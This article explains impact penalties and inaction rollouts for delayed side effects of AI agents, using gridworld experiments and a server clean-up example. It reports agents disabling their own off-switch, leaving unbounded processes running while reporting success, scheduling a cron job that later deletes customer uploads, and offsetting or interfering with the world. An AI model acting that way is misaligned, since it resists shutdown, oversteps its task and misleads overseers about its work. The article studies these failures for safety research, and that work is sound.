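# Delayed side effects of AI agent actions and inaction rollouts as a remedy

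## Impact penalties, baselines and agents whose actions take effect later

In AI safety research, a side effect is a change that an agent causes but that its task did not call for. Some side effects are delayed, with the harm coming several steps or several hours after the action. One proposed remedy for side effects is the impact penalty, which reduces the agent's reward in proportion to how much the agent has changed the world. Delayed effects are hard to penalize this way because there may be almost nothing to measure just after the action.

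Suppose a company asks a coding agent to keep a server's disk from filling up. At 3 p.m., the agent schedules a job to empty a folder of temporary files every night at 2 a.m. It gets the path wrong by one level, so the job will empty the parent folder, which also holds customers' uploads. Just after the change, the server differs from one without the job by a single line in a configuration file. The uploads are still there, the tests pass, and the agent reports that it has finished. The job deletes the uploads eleven hours later, when it first runs.

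The agent here is a language model with access to tools. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "AI agent" for a system, powered by a language model, that can plan and take actions over many iterations to reach a goal. A language model by itself only produces probabilities for the next piece of text, and cannot open or change a file. It acts through tool calls, each of which is a request to run a command or use a service. An agent framework, such as LangGraph or the OpenAI Agents SDK, passes these requests to the systems they act on. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) describes the cycle: the agent reasons, calls tools, observes the results and updates its state, repeating this until the task is complete or the run reaches a limit on turns, time or budget.

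The effects of a tool call in this cycle can continue after the call returns. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a command sent to the background returns an identifier immediately and keeps running while the agent does other things, according to Anthropic's current documentation. A command that reaches its time limit normally moves to the background instead of stopping. Claude can also schedule up to 50 tasks per session, using a tool that takes an expression in the format of cron, the standard Unix scheduler. Recurring tasks expire after seven days, a limit meant for loops that people forget. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a similar feature. OpenAI's *Automations* warns that these unattended runs carry "elevated risk" if the user has given Codex full access, since it may then change files and run commands without asking. The example uses in a training page with the same title,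 OpenAI's *Automations* (2026), include cleaning up a weekly data export, which is similar to the job on the company's server.

These two schedulers store a prompt, so the model runs again at the scheduled time. Claude Code also stops its background commands when it exits. But an agent with a shell and sufficient permissions can add a job to the operating system's scheduler, and that job will run whether or not the agent is still running. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the documentation and source code of five widely used agents and found that all five can start processes and schedule work, at least in part or as a non-default option.

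AI agents have left processes running after finishing a task. Shapira and colleagues gave several agents their own virtual machines, email accounts and shell access, and had twenty researchers try to break them over two weeks. One researcher asked an agent named Ash to write the time of its last check into a file and then watch that file for staleness. Ash started two shell scripts, one to update the file and one to monitor it, neither with a stopping condition, and reported "Setup Complete!" When asked what would happen with ten files, Ash correctly predicted wasted resources and processes that would be hard to kill later, but it left the scripts running and offered to build a more scalable version. The harm was only wasted computation, and the researchers had designed the requests to provoke loops, so the episode is weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use. Scheduled tasks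 in the study also frequently failed to run, so a pending effect may never occur.

### The penalty and its baseline

The side effects problem is older than language-model agents and comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximize a reward function that a designer writes. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, split the ideal reward into a part about the task and a part about how to behave in the environment regardless of the task. Designers can usually write the task part, but they are bound to leave something out of the environment part because it would have to cover everything that ought to stay as it is. An impact penalty is a coarse substitute for the environment part.

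Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the total reward at step $t$ as

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

Here $r(s_t, a_t)$ is the task reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. The actual next state is $s_{t+1}$, and $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline state it is compared with. The deviation measure $d$ gives the distance between the two, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that distance is penalized.

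The formula doesn't specify which effects the designer intended, so it relies on intended effects earning enough reward to outweigh their penalties. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that could walk through a vase to save time and a robot that has to break eggs to make an omelette. Suppose going around the vase reduces the reward by 1 point, making the omelette earns 50, and breaking either the vase or the eggs incurs a penalty of 10. The agent then walks around the vase and still makes the omelette. A ban on all irreversible actions would also protect the vase, but it would prevent the agent from making the omelette.

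The penalty depends on the choice of $s'$ and $d$. Two of the three usual baselines require the noop, the action of doing nothing for one step. Krakovna and colleagues define the noop as having the same effect as switching the agent off for that step, though what this means for a software agent is less clear. An agent following the inaction policy takes the noop at every step.

The simplest baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the agent began. Krakovna and colleagues test it in a small simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. Once he eats it, the world can't return to its starting state, and the agent incurs a penalty for a change it did not cause. The agent can avoid this penalty by taking the dish off the belt, which is interference. With either of the two deviation measures defined below, the trained agents removed the dish,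 although they could have reached their goal in the same number of steps without touching it.

The initial inaction baseline is the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing since the start of the task. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent gains nothing by stopping him. This baseline causes a problem in a second simulated room, where a vase on a belt will break unless the agent takes it off, which earns a reward. The vase breaks in the baseline, so the rescued vase counts as a deviation at every later step. The agent can end the resulting penalty by collecting its reward and then putting the vase back on the belt. This is undesirable offsetting, though offsetting, which means undoing one's own earlier effects, can also be what the designer wants. In the experiments with this baseline, nearly every penalty design that penalised taking the vase off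 the belt at all produced this behaviour.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to remove the agent's incentive to undo its own rescue. This baseline is the state that would hold had the agent done nothing instead of its last action. Each action incurs its penalty once, at the same time as its reward. After the rescue, the comparison starts from a world in which the vase is safe beside the belt, so putting it back on the belt doesn't reduce the penalty. Every penalty that Krakovna and colleagues combined with this baseline did well in both the sushi room and the vase room.

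### Measuring the deviation

One obvious deviation measure is how hard it would be to get from the actual state back to the baseline state. But once the agent has broken one vase, it can no longer return to the baseline state. The measure is then at its maximum, so breaking another ninety-nine vases adds no penalty.

Relative reachability, the measure that Krakovna and colleagues propose instead, looks at all the states the agent might want to reach and averages the loss:

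$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big)$$

$S$ is the set of all states, and $R(x; y)$ measures, from 0 to 1, how easily the agent can get from state $x$ to state $y$. It is 1 if the agent is already there and 0 if it can never get there. In the discounted version, it also shrinks with every step needed to get there. Breaking a hundred vases puts more states out of reach than breaking one, so the penalty is larger. Because of the maximum with zero, the penalty counts only losses of reachability, and an action that makes more states reachable adds nothing to it.

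Attainable utility, from Turner and colleagues, replaces states with goals. It takes a set $\mathcal{R}$ of auxiliary reward functions, which need have nothing to do with the task, and averages the change in how well the agent could do on each. In the notation of Krakovna and colleagues:

$$d_{AU}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|} \sum_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \big|V_r(s'_t) - V_r(s_t)\big|$$

$V_r(s)$ is the maximum discounted reward of kind $r$ that the agent could collect from state $s$ onwards. The idea is that breaking expensive factory equipment makes many goals harder to achieve, probably including whichever one the designer should have specified. Turner and colleagues drew the auxiliary rewards at random and found that as few as five could be enough in their test worlds. They count gains as well as losses because an agent that evades being switched off becomes better able to pursue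 nearly any goal, and a measure that counted only losses would not penalize this.

Neither measure helps much with the clean-up job, because both depend on what the agent could still bring about from a given state if it acted as well as possible. At one minute past three, acting as well as possible includes deleting the faulty line, which takes one more tool call. The uploads are therefore about as safe with the job as without it, and the penalty is close to zero. The agent isn't penalized when the job deletes the uploads at two in the morning either. The stepwise inaction baseline branches off from a server that already has the job in its schedule, so the uploads disappear from both the actual state and the baseline state.

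With the initial inaction baseline, the penalty would include the loss at two o'clock if the task were still running and the agent still collecting reward, but the incentive to offset would return. Krakovna and colleagues keep the stepwise baseline and add inaction rollouts, which run the current state and the baseline state forward with the agent doing nothing and compare the two futures.

### Four kinds of delayed effect

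How much such a comparison can reveal depends on what comes between the action and the harm. For software agents, four cases are worth separating.

1. A process is already running when the tool call returns. Ash's two scripts are of this kind, and so is a program that slowly fills a disk. Its effects build up from the first second, though at first they may be too small to notice.
2. A timer will fire. The clean-up job sits in the schedule as a line of text and does nothing whatever until two in the morning.
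3. A message is waiting for delivery. An agent may put an email in an outgoing queue in the afternoon, and the mail server may send it at night. Much of the harm, if there is any, comes when somebody reads the email and acts on it.
4. A change waits for a trigger from outside. A new version of a web service may start without complaint and fail only when enough visitors arrive. Agent products now offer triggers of this sort directly: among the cloud tasks that Anthropic gives as examples is one that waits for somebody to merge a change into one code library, then ports the change to a sister library in another programming language.

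A running process or a timer needs only time to take effect, but an email needs a recipient and a web service needs visitors. A simulation without recipients or visitors won't show the harm from an email or a web service, however long it runs. Real cases can combine both kinds, as when a timer sends an email.

Krakovna, Turner and their colleagues designed their penalties for reinforcement-learning agents in gridworlds, simulated rooms of a few squares each, where an episode might last twenty steps. Krakovna and colleagues used a perfect simulator to work out what would follow from each noop, and computed reachability between all pairs of states. They say the exact measure is intractable for anything more complex than a gridworld. Nobody can list the states of a company's server, and a language-model agent working there does not normally receive a reward after each tool call from which to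 subtract a penalty. Applying impact penalties to such agents therefore extends the theory. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) offers one such extension. It keeps the form of the attainable utility penalty but compares scores from a panel of overseers, such as smaller models, instead of attainable values.

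## The vase on the conveyor belt: how an inaction rollout catches a delayed harm

In the vase room, a conveyor belt carries a vase towards a fall, and the agent earns its reward by rescuing the vase. The agent could also cause a delayed harm in the same room. Suppose the vase is safe on a table that is in the agent's way, and the agent clears the table by putting the vase on the belt. If nobody touches the vase again, it falls off the end two steps later and breaks.

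Let $V(s)$ be 1 if the agent, starting from state $s$, could still end up with an intact vase, and 0 if it could not. This is relative reachability cut down to a single thing worth reaching. Suppose also that the agent stays close enough to lift the vase off the belt at any moment before it falls. With the stepwise inaction baseline, the comparisons come out like this:

| Time | Actual state | Baseline state | Penalty |
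|---|---|---|---|
| Just after the action | Vase on the belt, $V = 1$ | Vase on the table, $V = 1$ | 0 |
| One step later | Vase on the belt, $V = 1$ | Vase on the belt, $V = 1$ | 0 |
| Two steps later | Vase broken, $V = 0$ | Vase broken, $V = 0$ | 0 |

Just after the action, the two states differ, but the agent could pick the vase up again, so $V$ is 1 in both. One step later, the baseline branches off from a state where the vase is already on the belt, and a noop leaves it there. When the vase falls and breaks, it also breaks in the baseline, because a noop at the last step would not have prevented the fall. The agent therefore receives no penalty at any step for breaking the vase.

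With discounted reachability, the first penalty would be slightly above zero, because picking the vase up again takes a step. At a discount of 0.99 per step, it would be about 0.01. But this penalty is for moving the vase, and would be the same if the belt were standing still.

Lindner and colleagues attribute the problem to the stepwise baseline, which ignores every action before the last one. A delayed effect can therefore enter the penalty only if the deviation measure accounts for the future. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, illustrate this with an agent that drops a vase from a high-rise building. By the time the vase reaches the ground, a broken vase is the default outcome. Even so, later work such as *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses this baseline.

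### Running both states forward

The inaction rollout keeps the same baseline but makes the penalty compare predicted futures. A model of the environment applies a series of noops to both the actual state and the baseline state, producing a future for each. The vase rides along the belt and breaks in the future that starts from the actual state, but stays on the table in the one that starts from the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues credit inaction rollouts to Turner and colleagues, who proposed them for cases where the agent disrupts a process that takes several steps to complete.

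There is more than one way to turn two futures into a number. The relative reachability paper, in its 2019 revision, uses a discounted sum. Write $I(s)$ for the state that follows from $s$ after one noop, and $I^k(s)$ for the state after $k$ noops. The rollout value of a state is

$$RV(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, V(I^k(s))$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, so each later step counts for less. The factor $1-\gamma$ in front makes the weights add up to 1, so a vase that never breaks has a rollout value of 1 for any $\gamma$.

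The penalty is then a weighted difference of rollout values:

$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \sum_x w_x\, f\big(RV_x(s'_t) - RV_x(s_t)\big)$$

Apart from the rollout, this formula covers both deviation measures of the previous section. The index $x$ runs over states for relative reachability and over auxiliary rewards for attainable utility. The weights $w_x$ are usually equal, and $f$ is either $\max(\cdot, 0)$ or the absolute value.

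The agent doesn't have to work out an infinite sum at every step. Splitting off the first term gives

$$RV(s) = (1-\gamma)V(s) + \gamma\,(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\, V(I^{k+1}(s))$$

and everything after the first $\gamma$ is the rollout value of the next state, $I(s)$. So

$$RV(s) = (1-\gamma)\,V(s) + \gamma\, RV(I(s))$$

In the 2019 version of the paper, this recursion has $1-\gamma$ in front of both terms, which must be a mistake. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a vase that never breaks would then have a rollout value of about 0.11.

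With the correct recursion and $\gamma = 0.9$, the rollout value for the vase on the belt is easiest to calculate backwards from the break. Once the vase has broken, $V$ stays at 0, so the rollout value is 0. One step before the break, the rollout value is $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0 = 0.1$. Two steps before, just after the agent has put the vase on the belt, it is $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.19$. In the baseline state, the vase stays on its table and the rollout value is 1. The penalty is therefore $1 - 0.19 = 0.81$, compared with 0 without the rollout.

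The agent incurs this penalty for putting the vase on the belt, while it is still choosing what to do. If it then stands still, the actual and baseline states are identical, their rollouts are identical too, and no further penalty follows, even when the vase breaks. The stepwise baseline thus keeps its property of penalizing each action once. (An agent that has already incurred the penalty also gains nothing by going back for the vase, which is a problem in its own right.)

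Rollouts have no effect on the penalty if the environment changes only when the agent acts. In that case $I(s) = s$, so the recursion gives $RV(s) = V(s)$.

### Discounting and delay

If the vase breaks after $n$ steps instead of two, its rollout value is $1 - \gamma^n$ and the penalty is $\gamma^n$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the penalty halves with every six or seven steps of delay. If the vase breaks after 50 steps, the penalty is about 0.005, although the damage is the same. Increasing $\gamma$ to 0.99 raises that penalty to about 0.6, and the penalty then halves with about every 69 steps of delay.

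How much this matters depends on what the agent stands to gain. The robot from the previous section could save 1 point by walking through a vase, but would incur a penalty of 10 for breaking it. If the shortcut instead knocks the vase onto a belt that takes $n$ steps, the penalty is $10\gamma^n$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, this falls below 1 when the belt takes 22 steps or more, so the agent does best by taking the shortcut. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the belt would have to take at least 230 steps.

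The discount also gives the agent a reason to prefer later harms to earlier ones. If two routes both end in a broken vase, the route on which it breaks later gets a smaller penalty. The formula does not distinguish a harm that happens to come late from one that the agent has postponed.

A $\gamma$ closer to 1 requires a longer rollout, because the steps after the first $K$ carry a fraction $\gamma^K$ of the total weight. To cover 95 per cent of the weight, the agent needs 29 steps at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 299 at $\gamma = 0.99$. Rollouts of this length take little compute in a gridworld, but on a running server a step has no fixed length, so it isn't obvious what should count as one.

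The penalty can also miss a harm because it adds up each future before taking the difference, so an early gain can cancel a later loss. Suppose the value of some goal would stay at 0.5 if the agent did nothing, and the agent's action raises it to 1 for seven steps, after which it drops to 0 permanently. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the rollout value is about 0.52 after the action and 0.5 in the baseline. A penalty that counts only losses is then zero, despite the permanent loss. Applying $f$ at each step and then summing avoids the cancellation and gives a penalty of about 0.24. For the vase, both orders give the same answer because its value never rises above the baseline.

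### Comparing at one later step

Turner and colleagues don't add up the two futures. They run both forward to the same later time and compare the states they find there. In the notation used here, with a horizon of $n$ steps counted from the moment of choice, the penalty before scaling is

$$\sum_i \Big|V_i\big(I^{\,n-1}(s_{t+1})\big) - V_i\big(I^{\,n-1}(s'_{t+1})\big)\Big|$$

In one branch, the agent takes its action and then $n-1$ noops, and in the other it takes $n$ noops. Turner's essay *Attainable Utility Preservation* gives an example with $n = 5$, where the agent compares acting and then waiting four steps with waiting all five.

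For a permanent harm, this is all or nothing. A vase that breaks before the horizon counts in full, whether it breaks at once or at the last moment. A vase that breaks after the horizon doesn't count at all, provided that the agent could still rescue it at the horizon. The table compares the two methods for a vase that breaks a given number of noops after the action, with the single comparison made nine noops after the action:

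| Noops until the vase breaks | Discounted sum, $\gamma = 0.9$ | Discounted sum, $\gamma = 0.99$ | Single comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.39 | 0.91 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.61 | 0 |

The single comparison is better if the designer knows roughly how long harms take to develop. It doesn't favour slow harms over fast ones within its range, and its computation is finite. But an agent that can delay a breakage from the ninth step to the tenth avoids the whole penalty, whereas under the discounted sum the same delay would reduce the penalty only slightly.

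The single comparison can also miss a temporary harm. If an action blocks a doorway for six steps and the doorway then clears by itself, the two states at the ninth step may be identical, but the discounted sum would include the six blocked steps. Whether this matters depends on the designer, who may be willing to ignore a brief obstruction in a corridor but much less willing to ignore one in front of a fire exit.

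*Low impact agency* (2023), a review of proposals for agents that change little, identifies the length of the window as a central problem for such comparisons. It considers replacing the fixed rollout with a method in which the agent chooses a plan for the next $\tau$ steps, and that plan is compared with $\tau$ steps of inaction. This method counts the agent's later actions as well as its first, but it lets the agent offset its effects within the window and still misses effects that arrive afterward.

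### Harms the agent could still prevent

Without a rollout, the vase on the belt went unpenalized because the agent could have picked it up again. The definitions of the two deviation measures imply that this ability to pick it up is essential, and that the rollout adds nothing for some delayed harms. The argument below is derived from those definitions, not from experiments.

$V(s)$ describes the best the agent could do from $s$. Suppose the agent drops the vase from a high-rise and cannot catch it. The vase is still intact just after the drop, but no sequence of actions leads to an intact vase on a table, so $V$ is already 0. In the baseline state the agent is still holding the vase, and $V$ is 1. Comparing the two states one step after the drop therefore gives the full penalty of 1 while the vase is still in the air. A rollout gives the same penalty, since every later state after the drop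 also has a value of 0.

More generally, suppose the harm stays preventable for the first $m$ noops after the action and then becomes inevitable. Without a rollout, the penalty is 1 if $m = 0$ and 0 otherwise. With a discounted rollout, it is $\gamma^m$. The penalty therefore depends on the time until the agent can no longer prevent the harm, which may be much shorter than the time until the harm appears. If the belt carries the vase out of the agent's reach after one step and drops it after fifty, the rollout penalty at $\gamma = 0.9$ is 0.9.

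Taken literally, the high-rise example doesn't need a rollout if the penalty uses relative reachability, unless the agent could run downstairs and catch the vase but doesn't intend to. It also needs one if the deviation measure compares only what is there now, for instance by counting intact vases, because a falling vase is still intact.

The rollout thus matters most for harms that the agent could stop but by default will not, such as the clean-up job on the company's server. In a rollout, nobody deletes the faulty line, so the job runs and the uploads are missing from one of the two futures.

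### What the gridworld experiments measured

Experiments could in principle show how much the rollout helps. The relative reachability paper tests penalties in three small worlds: the sushi restaurant, the vase room and a room with a box in the agent's way. In the box room, the shortest route to the goal pushes the box into a corner, where it gets stuck permanently. A slightly longer route pushes the box sideways to a spot where the agent can move it again.

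The agents learned by tabular Q-learning, which keeps a separate estimate of future reward for every action in every state. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes, exploring less over time and not at all in the last 1,000. The scores come from a performance function that the agents never observed. Each score is an average over 20 random seeds, scaled so that 1 is the best possible behaviour and 0 is the unsafe behaviour.

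The researchers did use that score to choose $\beta$, the strength of the penalty, separately for each penalty in each world. A designer who could compute such a score in practice would hardly need an impact penalty, so the results are best read as what each design can achieve when well tuned.

An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 in the sushi restaurant and 0.98 in the vase room, so these two worlds test whether a penalty introduces bad behaviour. The interference and offsetting described in the previous section score 0.

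The box room tests whether a penalty prevents damage. The agent scored 0 without a penalty. It achieved near-optimal scores with relative reachability and attainable utility, whichever of the three baselines was used. With the simpler measure, based only on returning to the baseline state, it scored 0 for all three baselines because both routes make an exact return impossible.

These results don't isolate the effect of the rollout, because every run with the stepwise baseline used rollouts and there is no run without them to compare. The box room is the only world where a penalty had to prevent damage, but nothing there moves by itself, so $I(s) = s$ and the penalty is the same with or without a rollout.

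Turner and colleagues come closer, because they removed their design choices one at a time. They used five worlds, each meant to provoke a different failure. The agent could wedge a crate in a corner, bump into a pacing human, disable its own off-switch, rescue a vase from a belt and then put it back, or stop a pallet on its way to a human. Completing the task earned 1 point, and the side effect carried a 2-point penalty that the agent never saw. The default setting used 30 auxiliary reward functions, each of which gave every state a random value between 0 and 1.

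Most of the agents planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of their world and rolled states forward with noops until time step 9. The agent without rollouts used Q-learning and compared its action with a single noop.

| Version of the penalty | Baseline | Rollout | Worlds failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attainable utility penalty | Stepwise inaction | Yes | None |
| Without rollouts | Stepwise inaction | No | Off-switch |
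| Counting only losses | Stepwise inaction | Yes | Off-switch |
| Initial inaction | Initial inaction | Yes | Vase |
| Starting state | Starting state | Actual state only | Off-switch, pallet |
| No penalty | None | No | Crate, human, off-switch |

Only the off-switch world distinguishes the full penalty from the version without rollouts. In this world, the agent shuts down after two steps, too soon to reach its goal, unless it disables the switch. The best behaviour is to leave the switch alone and fail at the task.

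The version without rollouts disables the switch, and *Attainable Utility Preservation* explains why. The agent compares disabling the switch now with waiting one step and then pursuing an auxiliary goal as well as possible. The best way to pursue almost any goal includes disabling the switch at the next opportunity, so the agent stays on in both cases and the comparison shows almost no difference. If both branches continue with noops, however, the agent is still running in the branch where it disabled the switch and has shut down in the other.

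Turner and colleagues calculate the penalty when the auxiliary reward is 1 per step for staying on. The one-step comparison gives a penalty of 1, while a comparison with actual shutdown gives $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 250 at the $\gamma = 0.996$ of their experiments. Even with a stronger penalty, the one-step version leaves the switch alone only at settings so strict that the agent would never reach its goal in any of these worlds.

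The off-switch result is evidence for rollouts. As in the case derived above, the agent can still prevent the shutdown after one noop, so a measure of what it could achieve doesn't reflect the shutdown until the rollout passes the point where the agent can prevent it. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because the agent without rollouts also learned instead of planning, but the explanation for its failure doesn't depend on that difference. Turner and colleagues found that the length of the rollout made no difference as long as it left room for the relevant interaction, as one would expect with a delay of only two steps.

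Disabling an off-switch differs from putting a vase on a belt because the delayed event is a shutdown that the agent prevents, which the penalty counts as a gain in what the agent can do. The version that counted only losses therefore failed, even with rollouts. The relative reachability paper also uses the off-switch world, but it has no results there for its own rollouts because its method for computing them assumes a deterministic environment, and that world is not deterministic.

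The vase rooms in both papers contain the right kind of delayed harm, since an agent that rescues the vase and then puts it back on the belt causes it to break some steps later. But an agent with the stepwise baseline has no reason to put the vase back, and Turner and colleagues' agent without rollouts also left it alone. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, a later paper by Krakovna and colleagues, doesn't test whether rollouts help with delayed harm either, because its experiments run the baseline from the start of the episode and the damage in its test worlds is immediate. These papers argue that rollouts help with damage that an agent sets in motion and that arrives later, but they don't measure the benefit.

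Some later results suggest that agents can often avoid side effects without rollouts. *Attainable Utility Preservation* describes experiments in SafeLife, a benchmark from the Partnership on AI with large, randomly generated worlds. The agent earns reward for building grey patterns and breaking up red ones. It should also leave existing green patterns alone, though its reward doesn't depend on this. With a penalty based on one randomly generated auxiliary reward, and no environment model or rollouts, the agent completed most levels without side effects, although it had some trouble generalizing. Turner attributes this to significant changes in these worlds often being very hard to undo. A measure of attainable value detects such changes immediately, so the results provide little evidence about harms that stay preventable for a while.

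An experimenter could easily test this directly by giving the agent a shortcut that knocks a vase onto a belt, varying the length of the belt, and running the agent with and without rollouts. With a shortcut worth 1 point, a penalty of 10 for an immediate breakage and $\gamma = 0.9$, the discounted formula predicts that the agent will go around the vase if the belt takes 21 steps and knock it onto the belt if it takes 22.

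## The open door and the red light: delayed harms the rollout leaves uncorrected

An inaction rollout gives an agent a reason not to start a delayed harm, but no reason to stop one it has already started, and some tasks require starting one. Victoria Krakovna, who posts on the forum LessWrong as Vika, made this point with two small examples, a door and a red light, in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, July 2020). She traces both failures to the stepwise inaction baseline.

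In the door example, the agent's task is to go to the store, which requires opening the front door. The post mentions strangers coming in through the open door. Krakovna and colleagues' paper on future tasks uses a version that is easier to calculate, in which the wind knocks over a vase indoors unless the agent closes the door.

### What the agent pays for the door

With $V(s)$ defined as for the vase on the belt and $\gamma = 0.9$, the rollout value is 1 while the door is shut. Just after the agent opens the door, the vase is intact and the agent could still save it, but after one noop it is broken. The rollout value is therefore $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0 = 0.1$, and the penalty for opening the door is $1 - 0.1 = 0.9$.

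At the next step, the stepwise baseline starts with the door already open. The agent does nothing in that baseline, so the vase breaks and the rollout value is 0. If the real agent leaves for the store, the vase also breaks, and the agent gets no further penalty. If it closes the door, its rollout value is 1 while the baseline's is 0. A penalty that counts only losses, like relative reachability, ignores this difference, but one that counts all changes, like attainable utility, penalizes the agent by 1 for saving the vase.

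The table also includes the initial inaction baseline, again with rollouts. In that baseline, the agent never leaves the house and the door stays shut.

| | Stepwise baseline, losses only | Stepwise baseline, all changes | Initial inaction baseline, either measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the door | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Then leaving it open | 0 | 0 | 1 at every later step |
| Then closing it | 0 | 1 | 0 |

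With the stepwise baseline, no penalty strength makes the agent go to the store and close the door behind it. Suppose that the agent earns 50 points for reaching the store and loses 1 point through the delay if it stops to close the door, and that $\beta$ multiplies the penalty. If we ignore the agent's discounting of later rewards, leaving the door open is worth $50 - 0.9\beta$. Closing it is worth $49 - 0.9\beta$ if only losses count and $49 - 1.9\beta$ if all changes count. Leaving the door open is therefore better than closing it at every $\beta$, and above a $\beta$ of about 56, staying at home is better than either.

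With the initial inaction baseline, almost any value of $\beta$ makes the agent close the door and still go to the store. If the walk takes five steps, leaving the door open adds $5\beta$ to the penalty, so the agent closes it whenever $\beta$ is above 0.2. It still makes the trip as long as $\beta$ is below about 54. If the wind took longer to reach the vase, the agent would be penalized at each step while the door stood open, more heavily as the breakage came nearer, until it closed the door.

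According to *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, one reason to choose the stepwise baseline is that it avoids repeated penalties for a single action. In the door case, however, the repeated penalty is the agent's only reason to go back and close the door.

### The red light

The other example is a car on a straight road from A to B, with a reward for reaching B. The agent has to accelerate to get anywhere, and the car then keeps its speed by default. Further along is a red light, where a pedestrian is crossing. If the agent takes the noop there, the car runs the light and hits the pedestrian.

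When the agent accelerates, the rollout predicts the collision, and the agent receives the same penalty whether or not it later brakes. By the time the car reaches the light, driving on is the default, so it adds no penalty, while braking probably does. If the collision is one noop away, the penalties are the same as in the door example: 0.9 for accelerating, 0 for hitting the pedestrian, and 0 or 1 for stopping. An agent that brakes therefore receives at least as large a total penalty as one that hits the pedestrian. The initial inaction baseline compares the road with one on which the car never set off, so the agent has a reason to stop at the light and then accelerate again.

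Stuart Armstrong commented that the example suggests impact measures need more "semantic structure", since killing a pedestrian is bad and scaring a pigeon off the road is fine. Vika answered that the baseline should give the agent a reason to undo either effect, and that the deviation measure should make the pedestrian count for more. Vika's answer seems right about the example, because a larger weight on the pedestrian wouldn't help. It would raise the penalty for accelerating but leave the penalty for driving on at zero.

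### When undoing is desirable

Closing the door, braking, and putting the rescued vase back on the conveyor belt are all forms of offsetting, since the agent undoes an effect of its own earlier action. The stepwise baseline removes the incentive for all three by treating whatever the agent has already done as part of the normal state of the world. Vika describes the resulting trade-off: the baseline stops the agent from undoing its task, but also from cleaning up after itself. The starting state baseline would avoid this trade-off but would bring back interference.

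Vika considers offsetting undesirable if the effect is part of the task's objective, and desirable otherwise. In the vase room, the objective is to keep the vase from breaking. When an agent is sent to the store, the open door is not part of the objective. Lindner and colleagues generalize this by distinguishing states that are instrumental to the task, such as the open door, from consequences of completing it, such as the intact vase.

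There is also a case for leaving old changes alone even when they were not part of the objective. Turner and colleagues chose the stepwise baseline partly to allow for other agents, such as humans, who respond to what the agent does. *Low impact agency* argues that undoing something done long ago may cause severe harm because people may have made decisions based on it. If the agent left a side gate open last month and the neighbours now use it to reach the bus stop, locking it would inconvenience them. The review adds that even undesirable offsetting may do little damage within a short window.

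### Proposals for keeping the initial baseline

Vika proposes going back to the initial inaction baseline, letting it encourage every kind of offsetting, and using the task reward to protect the task's results. In the vase room, the designer would give the agent 1 point at every step at which the vase is intact, or off the belt, instead of a single reward for lifting it off. Putting the vase back would then end both the penalty and the reward, so the agent would leave it off the belt as long as the reward per step is larger than the penalty per step. The designer has to write only the task part of the reward, which designers can usually do.

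Where the designer can't write such a reward, Vika suggests a hybrid baseline. It works like the initial inaction baseline, except that its starting point moves to the current state whenever the agent receives a task reward. When the agent lifts the vase off the belt and collects its reward, the baseline restarts with the vase safe, so putting the vase back counts as a new deviation. On the way to the store, the agent receives no reward until the end, so it is still compared with a baseline in which the door is shut and has a reason to close it.

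The hybrid needs inaction rollouts at each restart and at the end of the episode. Suppose the agent reaches the store while the door is open and the wind hasn't yet reached the vase. Restarting the baseline then would make the open door part of the new baseline. A rollout at the restart predicts the breakage before the baseline changes, so the agent is penalized for it.

Vika also assumes that task rewards are sparse and contain no shaping terms, which are small extra rewards that guide an agent towards its goal. This matters in the door example because, if the agent earned a tenth of a point for each step towards the store, the reward for its first step outside would restart the baseline with the door open. If every step earned a reward, the hybrid would be the same as the stepwise baseline.

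Undiscounted relative reachability, counting only losses and combined with the initial inaction baseline, already handles the vase room and the door without a new reward. Krakovna and colleagues found that an agent with this penalty did not put the vase back, even with this baseline. An agent that has rescued the vase can still break it later, so it has lost no options and has no penalty to offset. By the same reasoning, this measure would penalize the agent for a vase that the wind has broken, and would give it no penalty if it closed the door in time. But with this baseline too, agents penalized only for losses disabled their off-switch. Undiscounted reachability also ignores anything the agent could still reverse, so an open door adds no penalty until it is too late to close it.

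### Objections and a causal alternative

Lindner and colleagues raise three objections to Vika's first proposal, which combines the initial baseline with a reward for states in which the task is done. One is that those states may have side effects, and a reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing the task may also be large enough to make it accept those side effects. This matters most when the agent can't get the result without the side effect. If it can reach the same result in a cleaner way, both ways earn the same reward per step, and the penalty still favours the cleaner one.

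Another objection is that many tasks never finish. An agent that controls a factory or trades shares collects rewards throughout, so the designer can't pick one condition and reward the agent for as long as it holds.

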